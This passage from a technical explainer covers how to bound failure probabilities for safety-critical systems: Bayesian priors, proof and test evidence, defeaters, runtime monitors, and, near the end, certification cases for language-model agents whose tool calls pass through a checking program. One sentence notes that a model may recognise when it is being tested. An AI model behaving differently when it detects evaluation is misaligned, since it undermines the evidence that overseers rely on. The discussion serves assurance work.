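If the component is imperfect, let its failure probability be q, and let s = (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ be its chance of getting through 1,000 demands. The answer is

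R = (0.9 + 0.1 s²) / (0.9 + 0.1 s).

| Failure probability if imperfect (q) | Chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.5% |
| 1 in 1,390 | 97.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

The lowest value is 97.4%, which occurs when the failure probability is about 1 in 1,390. A component much worse than that would probably have failed already, and a much better one probably won't fail soon. Spreading the 10% doubt over a range of failure probabilities can only raise the result, because the average of s² is never less than the square of the average of s. The spread makes the top of the fraction larger for the same bottom. Strigini and Povyakalo prove the general result for any number of past and future demands.

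The result depends heavily on the initial belief. With the same clean record, a 50% belief in perfection gives 83%, and a 10% belief gives 48%. With no belief in perfection, the formula reduces to R = s, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The assessor's stated beliefs then don't rule out a component that fails on 99% of demands and has a clean record only by extreme luck.

The prediction also weakens as it covers more demands. With a 90% prior belief and 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst-case probability of no failures is 99.6% over the next 100 demands and 92.7% over the next 10,000, and it approaches 90% as the number of demands grows without limit. For the next demand alone, the probability of failure is at most about 1 in 25,000. Without the prior belief, the same 1,000 tests support a limit of only 1 in 334 at 95% confidence. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the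 90% prior belief, and an authority should examine that figure at least as carefully as the tests.

A prior that looks cautious can produce an overly optimistic prediction. Suppose the assessor assumes that an imperfect component is equally likely to have any failure probability between 0 and 1. It would fail on half of all demands on average, which seems very pessimistic. But 1,000 clean demands rule out nearly all of those failure probabilities, and the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 drops to about 1 in 18,000. With the worst-case prior, it is 1 in 38.

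The worst-case prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving future demands differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence in a failure limit. An assessor who reuses the worst-case prior from one question for another will be too optimistic.

### Self-driving cars and observed failures

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to systems that sometimes fail. Their example is a self-driving car. Perfection isn't realistic for a car, so the prior belief concerns an engineering goal instead, which is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers in the United States. They asked how many miles without a death would make it 95% probable that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. This 95% is the probability that the claim is true, unlike the confidence level in Kalra and Paddock's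 calculation.

If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, they must rise to 19 to 1, a factor of just over two. This takes 69 million miles without a fatality in the worst case, where a car that misses the goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. That is more than the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated without using a prior belief.

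Deaths during testing change the results considerably. The table compares a uniform prior, which treats every death rate as equally likely before testing, with the worst case for an assessor who is 90% sure the goal is met.

| Deaths observed | Death rate to rule out, per mile | Miles with a uniform prior | Miles in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
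| 43 | 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

The worst case is so demanding because the assessor hasn't said how far below the goal the car's death rate might be. Zhao and colleagues assume only that it can't be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines can fail whatever the software does. The worst case puts the whole 90% at that value. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone in a few billion miles, so a single death is strong evidence that the car isn't that safe. Evidence for a higher minimum would therefore reduce the miles needed. If accident records could justify 10⁻¹², for example, the 3.88 billion miles would fall to about 2.2 billion.

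In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gave a general solution. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and states a belief for each. Their formulas then give the worst-case chance of handling the next m demands after any number of successes and failures. In one example, the software has to have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands:

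| Failures observed | Total demands with a uniform prior | Total demands in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Both columns are based on the same beliefs about three ranges, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The uniform prior also specifies how the belief is spread within each range. Few assessors could justify that extra detail, but it reduces the number of demands needed in the first row by 42,259.

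When perfection is the only stated belief, one failure reduces the worst case to zero. A perfect component can't fail, so the failure rules out the 90% belief in perfection and leaves no limit on how bad the component may be. Strigini and Povyakalo think this result is appropriate, because engineers who see a supposedly faultless product fail normally withdraw it and look for the cause. Salako and Muhammad show that, to get a better answer, an assessor would need beliefs about at least three ranges of failure probability in addition to the belief in perfection.

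Even then, the stated beliefs can limit how much confidence testing provides. In the example with three ranges, suppose the middle one ended at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. After a single failure, the worst-case chance of handling 46 more demands could never exceed 0.999⁴⁶, or 95.5%, so no amount of failure-free testing could bring it to 99%. An assessor should therefore check before testing whether the stated beliefs would allow confidence to recover after a failure.

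### When proof and tests share a mistake

The calculations so far assume that testers recognise failures. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined the effect of doubt about the assumptions behind the evidence. In their example, 4,603 failure-free tests give 99% confidence that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the tests are representative and independent, the doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Further tests can reduce the original 1% but not the added 1%. Similarly, if a wrong specification counts as a failed claim, an assessor who is 99% sure that the specification is right can be at most 99% sure of the result of a proof.

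If the doubts were independent, an assessor could multiply 2% by 1% to get a combined doubt of 0.02%. But suppose the doubts about the assumptions share a source, a 1% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the system must do. That misunderstanding would make both the specification and the testers' definition of failure wrong, so the combined doubt would be 1%, fifty times as high.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled this link with a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which uncertain facts influence which others. It includes whether the specification is correct and whether the testers' method of recognising failures is correct, and doubt about one raises doubt about the other. In a reasonably plausible example, adding a successful proof to a successful test campaign cut doubt about the claim to a third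 of its previous level. This is a worthwhile gain, but much smaller than the one obtained by multiplying the doubts from proof and testing as if they were independent.

They also found cases in which a successful proof lowered the overall confidence. In an invented example, an assessor is 95% sure after a clean test campaign that the specification is right. If it is right, the doubt about the system is 1%. If it is wrong, the testers have been looking for the wrong failures, and the doubt is 50%. The total doubt is about 3.5%. A proof of the right specification would be hard and have a 30% chance of success, whereas the wrong specification is so weak that its proof is certain to succeed. When the proof succeeds, the probability that the specification is wrong therefore rises from 5% to about 15%. The proof removes the 1% doubt that applied if the specification was right, but the total doubt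 still rises to about 7.5%.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. The possibility is at least a good reason to be suspicious of a proof that succeeded too easily, and to check which behaviours the specification rules out.

Developers can weaken the link by taking the proof's specification and the definition of failure from different sources. The brake's proof depends on a formula for stopping distance, but a tester on a track only checks whether the car touches the dummy. If the formula is wrong, the track test will reveal the error, whereas a test bench that compares the controller's output with the same formula would miss it. Separate sources don't remove every common mistake, since both groups of engineers may have overlooked that pedestrians sometimes run. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and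 Rushby, 2025) addresses the wider problem of confidence in a whole argument, with a probabilistic method that follows the way an assurance case breaks down its claims.

### Where the prior belief comes from

There is reason to doubt an expert's figure of 90%. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products in a career and seldom learns how reliable the good ones were.

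They suggest two kinds of evidence. A company can point to similar products that it developed in the same way and that proved free of faults. It can also estimate how many faults remain in a product from the usual number before verification and the share that its verification methods are known to catch. By the formula for failure-free tests, a company would need 29 faultless earlier products to show, at 95% confidence, that at most one in ten of its products is imperfect. To show that at most one in 100 is imperfect, it would need 299 comparable products, which is more than most makers of safety systems will ever build.

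No one can be certain that the earlier products were faultless either, because a fault may not have caused a failure yet. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore claim only that the products were "almost perfect". Long, trouble-free use shows that a product's failure probability is zero or very close to it, and the worst-case calculation still gives useful results with this weaker claim. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops this use of operating experience from similar systems.

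*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed an experiment to check the whole chain of reasoning, from the confidence that safety standards create to the prediction of failure-free operation. Until companies publish such data, a prior of 90% is mainly an expert's opinion. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that the evidence isn't widely available and expect the method to suit organisations that keep good internal records. An authority can still use the method in reverse, by calculating from the tests how strong a prior the developer's claim requires and asking whether that prior is defensible.

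### Moving the belief to a simple guard

Even modest confidence that a neural network is perfect seems unattainable. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect, or even possibly perfect, model seems unlikely in any real application. For example, the developers of the brake's camera expect it to misjudge some distances, so its probability of perfection is zero before testing begins.

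The usual reply is that the belief can be about a part of the system other than the network. Zhao and colleagues base their 90% figure on simple safety subsystems that can bring the car to a safe stop. These subsystems don't use machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional means. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, these subsystems are the simple channel and the learned system is the complex one.

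Suppose the camera-based brake fails in one encounter in 1,000. The developer adds a radar and a short program that brakes when the radar detects an object within the trigger distance. After a proof and a bench test, the assessor puts the probability that the program is imperfect at 1 in 100. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 100,000, but that figure would be right only if the radar never missed a pedestrian.

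Littlewood and Rushby are clear that perfection must cover the whole channel, including its sensors, and that the match between a monitored signal and the real event varies from one demand to the next. It is therefore a matter of reliability. The limit for the brake has to be

P(both fail) ≤ P(camera brake fails and radar misses the pedestrian) + P(camera brake fails) × P(program is imperfect).

The last product is still 1 in 100,000. If the radar misses one pedestrian in 50, independently of the camera, the two sensors fail together in 1 in 50,000 encounters. But if the radar misses every pedestrian the camera misses, perhaps small children, they fail together in 1 in 1,000, and the guard adds no protection. The reply therefore works for the guard's program but not for its perception. To show with 95% confidence that both sensors fail together in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, the developer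 needs 29,956 encounters without a joint failure. Cars with human drivers can record these.

A guard can also create danger by acting when it shouldn't. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their flight displays went blank. A monitor had detected a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered impossible. It treated the reading as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset, although the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked exactly as specified, so a proof that its software met the specification would have succeeded.

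In another case, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe in 2005 because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer used its output only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier and probably caused few false alarms. They recommend taking the properties to monitor directly from the safety case, because the mistake is often in the requirements for individual components.

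How confident we must be that a guard is perfect therefore depends on how serious the consequences of a false alarm are. Littlewood and Rushby consider a modest claim of perfection enough for a warning that pilots can check. If the consequences are serious, they call for a probability of imperfection of around 1 in a million with respect to false alarms, or around 1 in 1,000 if tests also show that an imperfect guard would rarely raise one. False alarms from the brake's guard are serious because they cause ghost braking. If its radar mistakes a metal drain cover for a pedestrian, the car will brake for the cover every time, even if the program that gives the command is perfect.

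## Arguing that the evidence is sufficient, and keeping it so after release

A safety case can have a gap even when the developer has a valid proof, a clean test record and a calculation that combines them. The gap is usually in the connection between the proof and the tests. Testers may have counted something slightly different from what the proof assumed, or everyone may have relied on a condition without checking it. New gaps can appear after release because traffic and software keep changing.

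### Five checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can apply the same checks to any case that joins a proof to a confidence bound:

1. Every hazard leads to a claim. The brake needs one claim about collisions and another about ghost braking.
2. The event that testers count is the exact negation of the assumption in the proof. If the proof needs a good estimate in every frame, testers count encounters with at least one bad frame.
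3. The test cases come from the same population as the cases in use, or the developer has corrected for the difference.
4. The developer has added up the failure probabilities and, separately, the permitted shares of wrong limits, α. Five limits at 95% confidence each guarantee only 75% for all five together.
5. The case names everything that nobody has proven or measured, and gives an argument for it.

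If a case passes the first four checks and the arguments under the fifth are right, its top claim follows from the union bound and the rule that P(unsafe) ≤ P(A fails). If one of those arguments is wrong, the calculation may have little bearing on the real car.

### The brake's argument as a tree

This example uses the version of the brake with a 2-metre margin for the camera. Testers stage encounters with a dummy and measure pedestrian behaviour separately, from traffic recordings. The numbers are again illustrative.

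- **Top claim:** in its operating domain, the brake fails to stop in time in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters and brakes for nothing at most once in 40,000 hours, with 95% confidence in both limits together.
  - **Collisions:** at most 1 in 1,000 encounters.
    - *Proof:* if every assumption on the list holds, the car stops short of the pedestrian.
    - *Measurement:* an assumption about the car, such as distance error, grip or braking delay, fails in at most 0.0008 of encounters. Testers staged 4,889 encounters without a violation (98% confidence).
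    - *Measurement:* the pedestrian's behaviour falls outside the theorem in at most 0.0002 of encounters. Analysts examined 19,559 recorded encounters and found no such case (98% confidence).
  - **Ghost braking:** at most once in 40,000 hours.
    - *Measurement:* the program ran for 184,207 hours in ordinary cars, without access to the brakes, and never ordered a stop for nothing (99% confidence).
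  - **Judgement:** the list of assumptions is complete, these are the only two hazards, the proof checker accepted a valid proof, and the sampled encounters and journeys resemble those in use.

The two collision limits add up to 0.001, and the three permitted shares of wrong limits (2%, 2% and 1%) add up to 5%. Ghost braking has its own target, so it does not count toward the 1 in 1,000, but its limit could also be wrong and therefore uses part of α.

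### A tree that fails

Suppose the developer changes one line of this tree so that testers count an encounter as a violation only if the average distance error over its 40 frames exceeds 2 metres. Developers often report average errors, and a reviewer reading down the tree would find the same 2 metres in the proof and in the measurement.

The proof is valid only if the limit holds in every frame. In an encounter with 40 estimates, four could be 9 metres too long just when the car should begin to brake, and the other 36 exact. The average error would be 0.9 metres, so the testers would record no violation, however many such encounters they observed. But the car would brake 0.2 seconds late and travel 2.8 metres further at 50 km/h. That would use up the 2-metre margin, and with the longest delay and weakest grip that the theorem allows, the car would need 78 cm more stopping distance than it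 has.

The tree fails the second check. To find the fault, a reviewer can write the assumption and the counted event side by side and look for an encounter that violates the assumption without being counted. More trials would only tighten the limit on how often the wrong event occurs.

### When the tests come from a simulator

Simulated tests fail the third check unless the developer allows for the difference between the simulator and the road. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, break this difference into parts. They propose to prove that no failure occurs in one region of situations, sample the situations outside it, and show that the remaining failure probability is below a threshold θ. Their sufficient condition is

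observed failure rate + sampling error + system-model error + environment-model error < θ.

The sampling error is the difference between the failure rate in a finite number of runs and the rate the simulator would show in unlimited runs. The system-model error arises because the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, and the environment-model error because simulated traffic and weather differ from what the car will meet.

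Suppose θ is 0.001 for the brake, the observed rate is 0.0002 and the sampling error is at most 0.0001. The two modelling errors may then total at most 0.0007. Each error enters as an absolute value, so they can't cancel. A simulator with too much fog uses up part of the threshold even though it makes the brake look worse than it is.

The condition is a useful list of what a developer must account for, but it doesn't supply the numbers. He and colleagues describe their proposal as a roadmap and acknowledge that both modelling errors are hard to calculate. For the sampling error they mention the central limit theorem, which approximates the error with a bell curve. This works badly for rare failures. If a test campaign finds no failures, the usual estimate of the spread is zero, and so is the calculated error. The exact Clopper–Pearson limit avoids this problem. Any limit on the sampling error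 holds only at some confidence level, so its α should be included in the total.

### Doubt about the argument itself

The judgements at the bottom of the tree have no failure probability attached, yet any of them could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument is sound. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then

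P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

In one example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. For that reader, the overall probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

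The same arithmetic applies to a safety case that arrives at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model or the specification is wrong:

| Failure probability if the model or specification is wrong | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The calculated 10⁻⁶ would be right overall only if the system were just as safe with a wrong model as with a right one. The same doubt matters much less for a target of 1 in 1,000. If the brake would fail in 1 in 100 encounters under a wrong model, a 1% chance that the model is wrong raises the failure probability by about a tenth. The formula takes probabilities of failure as inputs, so an assessor has to convert a 95% confidence limit into one first, for instance by the Bayesian methods described earlier.

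The right size for this doubt is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals do. They regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Safety cases usually get closer checking than scientific papers, but a reviewer who claims a doubt far below 1 in 1,000 should be able to explain why.

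They suggest splitting the doubt into three parts: whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct. For the brake, the theory is the physics of a decelerating car, which nobody disputes. The calculation is short enough for two people to repeat independently. Most of the doubt is about the model, which left out the oversized tyres.

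A flawed argument can generally overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the calculated risk is extremely small, almost any other value is higher, so an error is more likely to be an understatement. A second, independent argument reduces the doubt about the first. It helps less if the two could share a mistake, as a proof and a test based on the same wrong requirement do.

### Searching for defeaters

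The most direct way to reduce this doubt is to look for the flaw. This search is central to the method Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A defeater is a specific reason a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not work. The developer must show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt and show that its risk is negligible. The finished case records each defeater and the response to it.

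The method also restricts developers to building arguments from a small set of step types, originally five and now six. Each step can have a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the reasoning is valid. Evidence enters in two stages, first as a claim about what someone measured and then as a claim about what the measurement means. In one example, tests reach a specified coverage of the code, and the developer concludes that the program contains no unreachable code. The side-claim might require that the testers measured coverage on the compiled program, not the source code.

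In the brake's tree, the measured claim is that testers saw no violation in 4,889 staged encounters. The useful claim is that violations occur in at most 0.0008 of encounters. Inferring the second from the first requires a side-claim that the encounters were independent and representative and that the software stayed the same throughout. Writing down the side-claim gives reviewers specific assumptions to challenge. For example, a reviewer might object that the camera recognises the dummy more easily than a person in a dark coat. The developer could respond by comparing the camera's errors on dummies and on real people at the same distances.

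*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a published argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One of its claims is that incident monitoring will detect every novel attack within a day. The argument includes a defeater against this claim but no decision on whether to mitigate it or accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and nobody can remove it, the case fails. According to the paper, practitioners have to set the thresholds for acceptable doubt themselves.

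Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for defeaters to continue until no credible new information would change the assessment. That is the right aim, but a reviewer can't easily tell whether a case has reached it. The oversized tyres, for example, are an obvious defeater only after someone has thought of them. It makes sense to have people who didn't write the case do the search, and to ask them to report the defeaters they considered as well as those they couldn't answer.

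### Putting a number on confidence in the argument

Some researchers go further and calculate how confident a reviewer should be in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this confidence from any probability stated in the claim itself. For example, a reviewer could be 90% or 99% sure that the brake fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters.

The simplest methods calculate confidence in the top-level claim from confidence in the evidence. A reviewer can multiply the confidence in all the sub-claims, if they are independent, or add up the doubts, which is safe even if they aren't. With 50 pieces of evidence at 99% confidence each, multiplying gives 61% confidence and adding the doubts gives 50%. Adding more checks to the same case would lower both figures. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed both calculations but no longer recommend them for general use, because the resulting confidence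 in the top-level claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument.

The new method handles a step in the argument differently depending on why it has several sub-claims. If the sub-claims cover different situations, a doubt about one affects only that situation. If they support the same conclusion in different ways, as testing and static analysis might, the reviewer's confidence can rise from one level to the next.

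There is good reason to be wary of such figures. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques, most based on Bayesian networks or on Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. They looked for a case in which each technique gives an implausible answer and found one for nine of the twelve. For two of the others, the original papers contained no worked example that they could reproduce. For the last, they reproduced the example but could not build a plausible counterexample from it.

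Two weaknesses recurred. Strong evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence for another, and the result could depend on how finely the developer divided the hazards. For example, suppose a case lists 21 hazards, with full confidence that 20 are under control and no evidence about the last. A simple average gives 95%. If the developer splits each of the 20 into five smaller hazards, the average rises to 99%, although nobody has learned anything about the last hazard.

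Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work and found little beyond illustrative examples. One research group had run an experiment with 31 master's students, but used the same data to set up the technique and to assess it. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends using them to help decide whether to release a critical system.

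In a version of their report submitted in March 2026, Bloomfield and Rushby state that their method isn't susceptible to these counterexamples. This is plausible for missing evidence, because they check the logic first, then search for defeaters, and calculate confidence only for a case that has passed both. A case that lacked evidence about a hazard would fail before any averaging began. But avoiding known counterexamples doesn't show that the confidence figures are accurate, and Graydon and Holloway ask for controlled experiments or historical studies. For now, the figures are more useful for deciding which part of a case needs more evidence than for deciding whether to accept the case, and Bloomfield and Rushby likewise treat them as an additional tool.

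### Monitoring the assumptions in use

After release, a runtime monitor can check some assumptions directly, such as whether the driver is pressing the accelerator, but others can't be observed directly. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate, while the system runs, the probability that such assumptions hold. They first prove that the system is safe under a stated combination of assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded data, so that when a monitor outputs a probability of 80%, its assumption holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the monitors' outputs into one figure, for example by multiplying them.

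As in the brake's calculation, the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold. So if the combined monitor overstates the probability that they hold by at most some amount, its estimate overstates the probability of safety by at most the same amount.

Multiplying the probabilities that a proof's assumptions hold treats those assumptions as independent. If a proof needs two assumptions and each holds with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81. If low sun tends to break both at once, the probability that both hold is higher than 0.81, so the product is conservative. But when a proof needs only one of two sensors to work, a shared cause of failure makes assuming independence too optimistic, as with other redundant channels.

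Ruchkin and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that must climb a hill within a time limit and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table shows how well the monitors separated safe outcomes from unsafe ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.699 | 0.796 |
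| Second assumption only | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Bayesian combination, trained on data from both monitors | 0.760 | 0.917 |

Both combinations did better than either monitor alone. The probabilities themselves were less accurate. The product differed from the observed frequency of safe outcomes by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. The brake's target is 1 in 1,000, so an error of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the target.

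Monitors like these can therefore signal when a system should slow down or hand over control, but they can't establish that its probability of failure is low. A developer who wants to claim credit for a monitor should test the monitor and the brake together and count the encounters in which an assumption fails and no safe response follows in time. The developer should also set a limit on false alarms.

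### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in the conditions of use. A fleet can detect one kind by recording how often each condition occurs. The brake's illustrative failure budget has a reserve of 0.00018 when the lens is dirty in 5% of encounters. If tests have confirmed the budget's limits, the developer can calculate when that reserve runs out. The permitted failure probability is 0.004 with a dirty lens but only 0.0004 with a clean lens and the sun high. Each encounter that shifts from the second condition to the first therefore has a permitted failure probability 0.0036 higher, and the reserve runs out when the lens is dirty in 10% of encounters. Before selling the first car, the developer can set that share as the trigger for a review.

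This doesn't help if the failure probability within a condition rises, perhaps because a new style of winter coat causes more camera errors. The fleet then has to be checked for violations of the assumptions themselves, for example by comparing the camera's distance estimates with a radar's. The running score described earlier for ending a test campaign can also raise an alarm if it is set up to rise with violations instead of successes. To compare a violation rate of 1 in 200 with the permitted 1 in 1,000, the score is multiplied by 5 for each violation and by about 0.996 for each encounter without one.

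An alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. While the true rate is within the limit, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. If the rate has risen to 1 in 200, the alarm comes after fewer than 1,200 encounters on average, which a thousand cars with eight encounters each per year would collect in less than two months. The developer should restart the score regularly, say every quarter, because a long good period pushes it so low that a later rise in the rate would take much longer to trigger the alarm. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, again at most 5%.

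### What survives an update

After a change, the developer must check whether the new system still matches the proof's model and specification, and whether each sample still represents the version and operational profile in use.

| Change | Proof | Measurements to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained camera network | Stands | Distance errors and ghost braking |
| New controller | Repeat | The match between program and proof, and ghost braking; also distance errors, if the car now approaches pedestrians differently |
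| New tyres or brakes | Stands, if the assumed limits stay the same | Deceleration, braking delay and the error in the measured speed |
| Sale in another country | Stands for the situations it covers | Pedestrian behaviour, distance errors, grip and ghost braking |
| Theorem extended to walking pedestrians | Repeat | The new assumptions, such as a maximum walking speed |

A retrained camera network is the most common of these changes, and it can be tested without repeating the drives because the estimates that matter come before the car brakes. An independent body that has kept the images from the 4,889 staged encounters can run the new network on them and count violations using its estimates and the grip and delay measured at the time. This is valid only if the developer has never trained or tuned the network on these images, α covers every attempt, and the recordings still resemble current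 traffic. Ghost braking also needs a new check, which can be done the same way with recordings of ordinary driving.

Someone has to keep track of which claim depends on which evidence. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose that each claim carry a link to its evidence, an estimate of the effort needed to replace that evidence, and, where relevant, the name of the monitor that checks its assumption. A violation of that assumption in use reopens the claim. After an update, the developer sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decides whether each invalid or uncertain one needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review.

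They have built only the part for the period before release, and illustrated it with a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. When the results from one of their two verification tools change, a program rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance case. People still have to link the results from the other tool by hand. The proposal also reopens a claim when a numerical confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, and Graydon and Holloway's objections would apply to that score. The European standards organisation ETSI has a technical specification on continuous auditing, TS 104 008.

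### What operational records must contain

Cars in use produce far more data than any test campaign, but the records often lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when the log for a self-driving car's safety monitor records a failure but not its type. The monitor allows or blocks the car's planned manoeuvres, so it can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one.

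They used conservative Bayesian inference, with an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor makes at most about 1.1 wrong decisions in 10 billion. As long as no failure occurs, ignoring the types doesn't change the number of decisions needed for 95% confidence. After a single failure, it can change that number greatly. If the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the types needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the same limit, while one who takes them into account needs about 10 trillion.

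The reason is that a good monitor might hardly ever make one particular kind of mistake, so making it even once is strong evidence that a monitor isn't good. An assessor who can't rule out that a good monitor would never make that mistake loses all confidence after seeing it once, and no amount of later success restores that confidence. When the log doesn't show the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types (three combinations for two failures) and using the lowest.

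A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year and make 20 decisions a second produce 10 billion decisions in about three hours and 10 trillion in about four months. Successive decisions in one car are far from independent, so evidence accumulates much more slowly than the number of decisions. The advice to record missed pedestrians and ghost braking separately from the first day matters more than the exact figures, because nobody may be able to separate them later.

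Investigators may be unable to tell whether a decision was right, even from a detailed log. If the monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may never have been a risk of one. Investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, so the log must include the sensor data from before it, the software version and the driving conditions. The reconstruction also depends on a model of how other road users would have reacted, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't account for errors in that model.

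Their results also apply only until the next significant software update or change of environment. They cite Bayesian methods that carry some confidence over from an earlier version to a later one, but the assessor then has to justify believing that the change made the system no worse.

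## Certification cases for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Its developer can build a certification case much as the brake's developer did, by proving the properties that have a written specification, testing the rest on samples and adding up the failure probabilities. But people can ask an agent for almost anything, some will try to make it misbehave, and the model may recognise when it is being tested. These conditions weaken the evidence from sampling more than they weaken the proofs.

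### What a proof can cover

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop might read customers' messages, look up their orders and instruct the payment system to send money. The model's text is unpredictable, but each tool call has a fixed form, such as an order number and an amount. A small conventional program can check each call before the tool receives it, just as a shield checks a learned planner's commands before they reach the car.

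Suppose the program refuses any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above the order's price. The total starts at zero and no permitted call can raise it above the price, so it never exceeds the price, whatever the model writes. Rules about permissions and the sequence of actions can be proved in the same way. As with the shield, the proof still holds if the model is replaced.

| Claim about the refund agent | Evidence | What the evidence depends on |
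|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the price | Proof | The database holds the right price, and every payment goes through the checking program |
| An identity check comes before every payment | Proof | The identity check detects impostors, which testers have to measure |
| No order receives the same refund twice | Proof | The payment system reports correctly whether money went out |
| The agent understood the request | Sample | The people who label the conversations can tell what the customer wanted |
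| The answer is not harmful | Sample | The judge recognises harmful answers |

A refund can obey every rule in the table and still go to a customer who wanted an exchange. No formula defines what a customer meant, so developers can only measure how often the agent interprets requests correctly.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that enforce such rules. Agent-C turns rules about the order of actions into logical constraints and uses a solver to keep the model within them. With Agent-C, the model broke no rules on benchmarks for retail and airline tasks. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and found 90.1% of the relevant rules in its tests. A proof that an agent obeys the extracted rules would not cover the rules ShieldAgent missed.

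### Three layers with a probability each

In a May 2026 position paper, Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing an agent's safety case into three layers. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check whether the residents are drinking enough, bring water if necessary and disturb nobody during rest periods.

| Layer | What it checks | In the example |
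|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan fits the request and the rules, before the robot observes its surroundings | Rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
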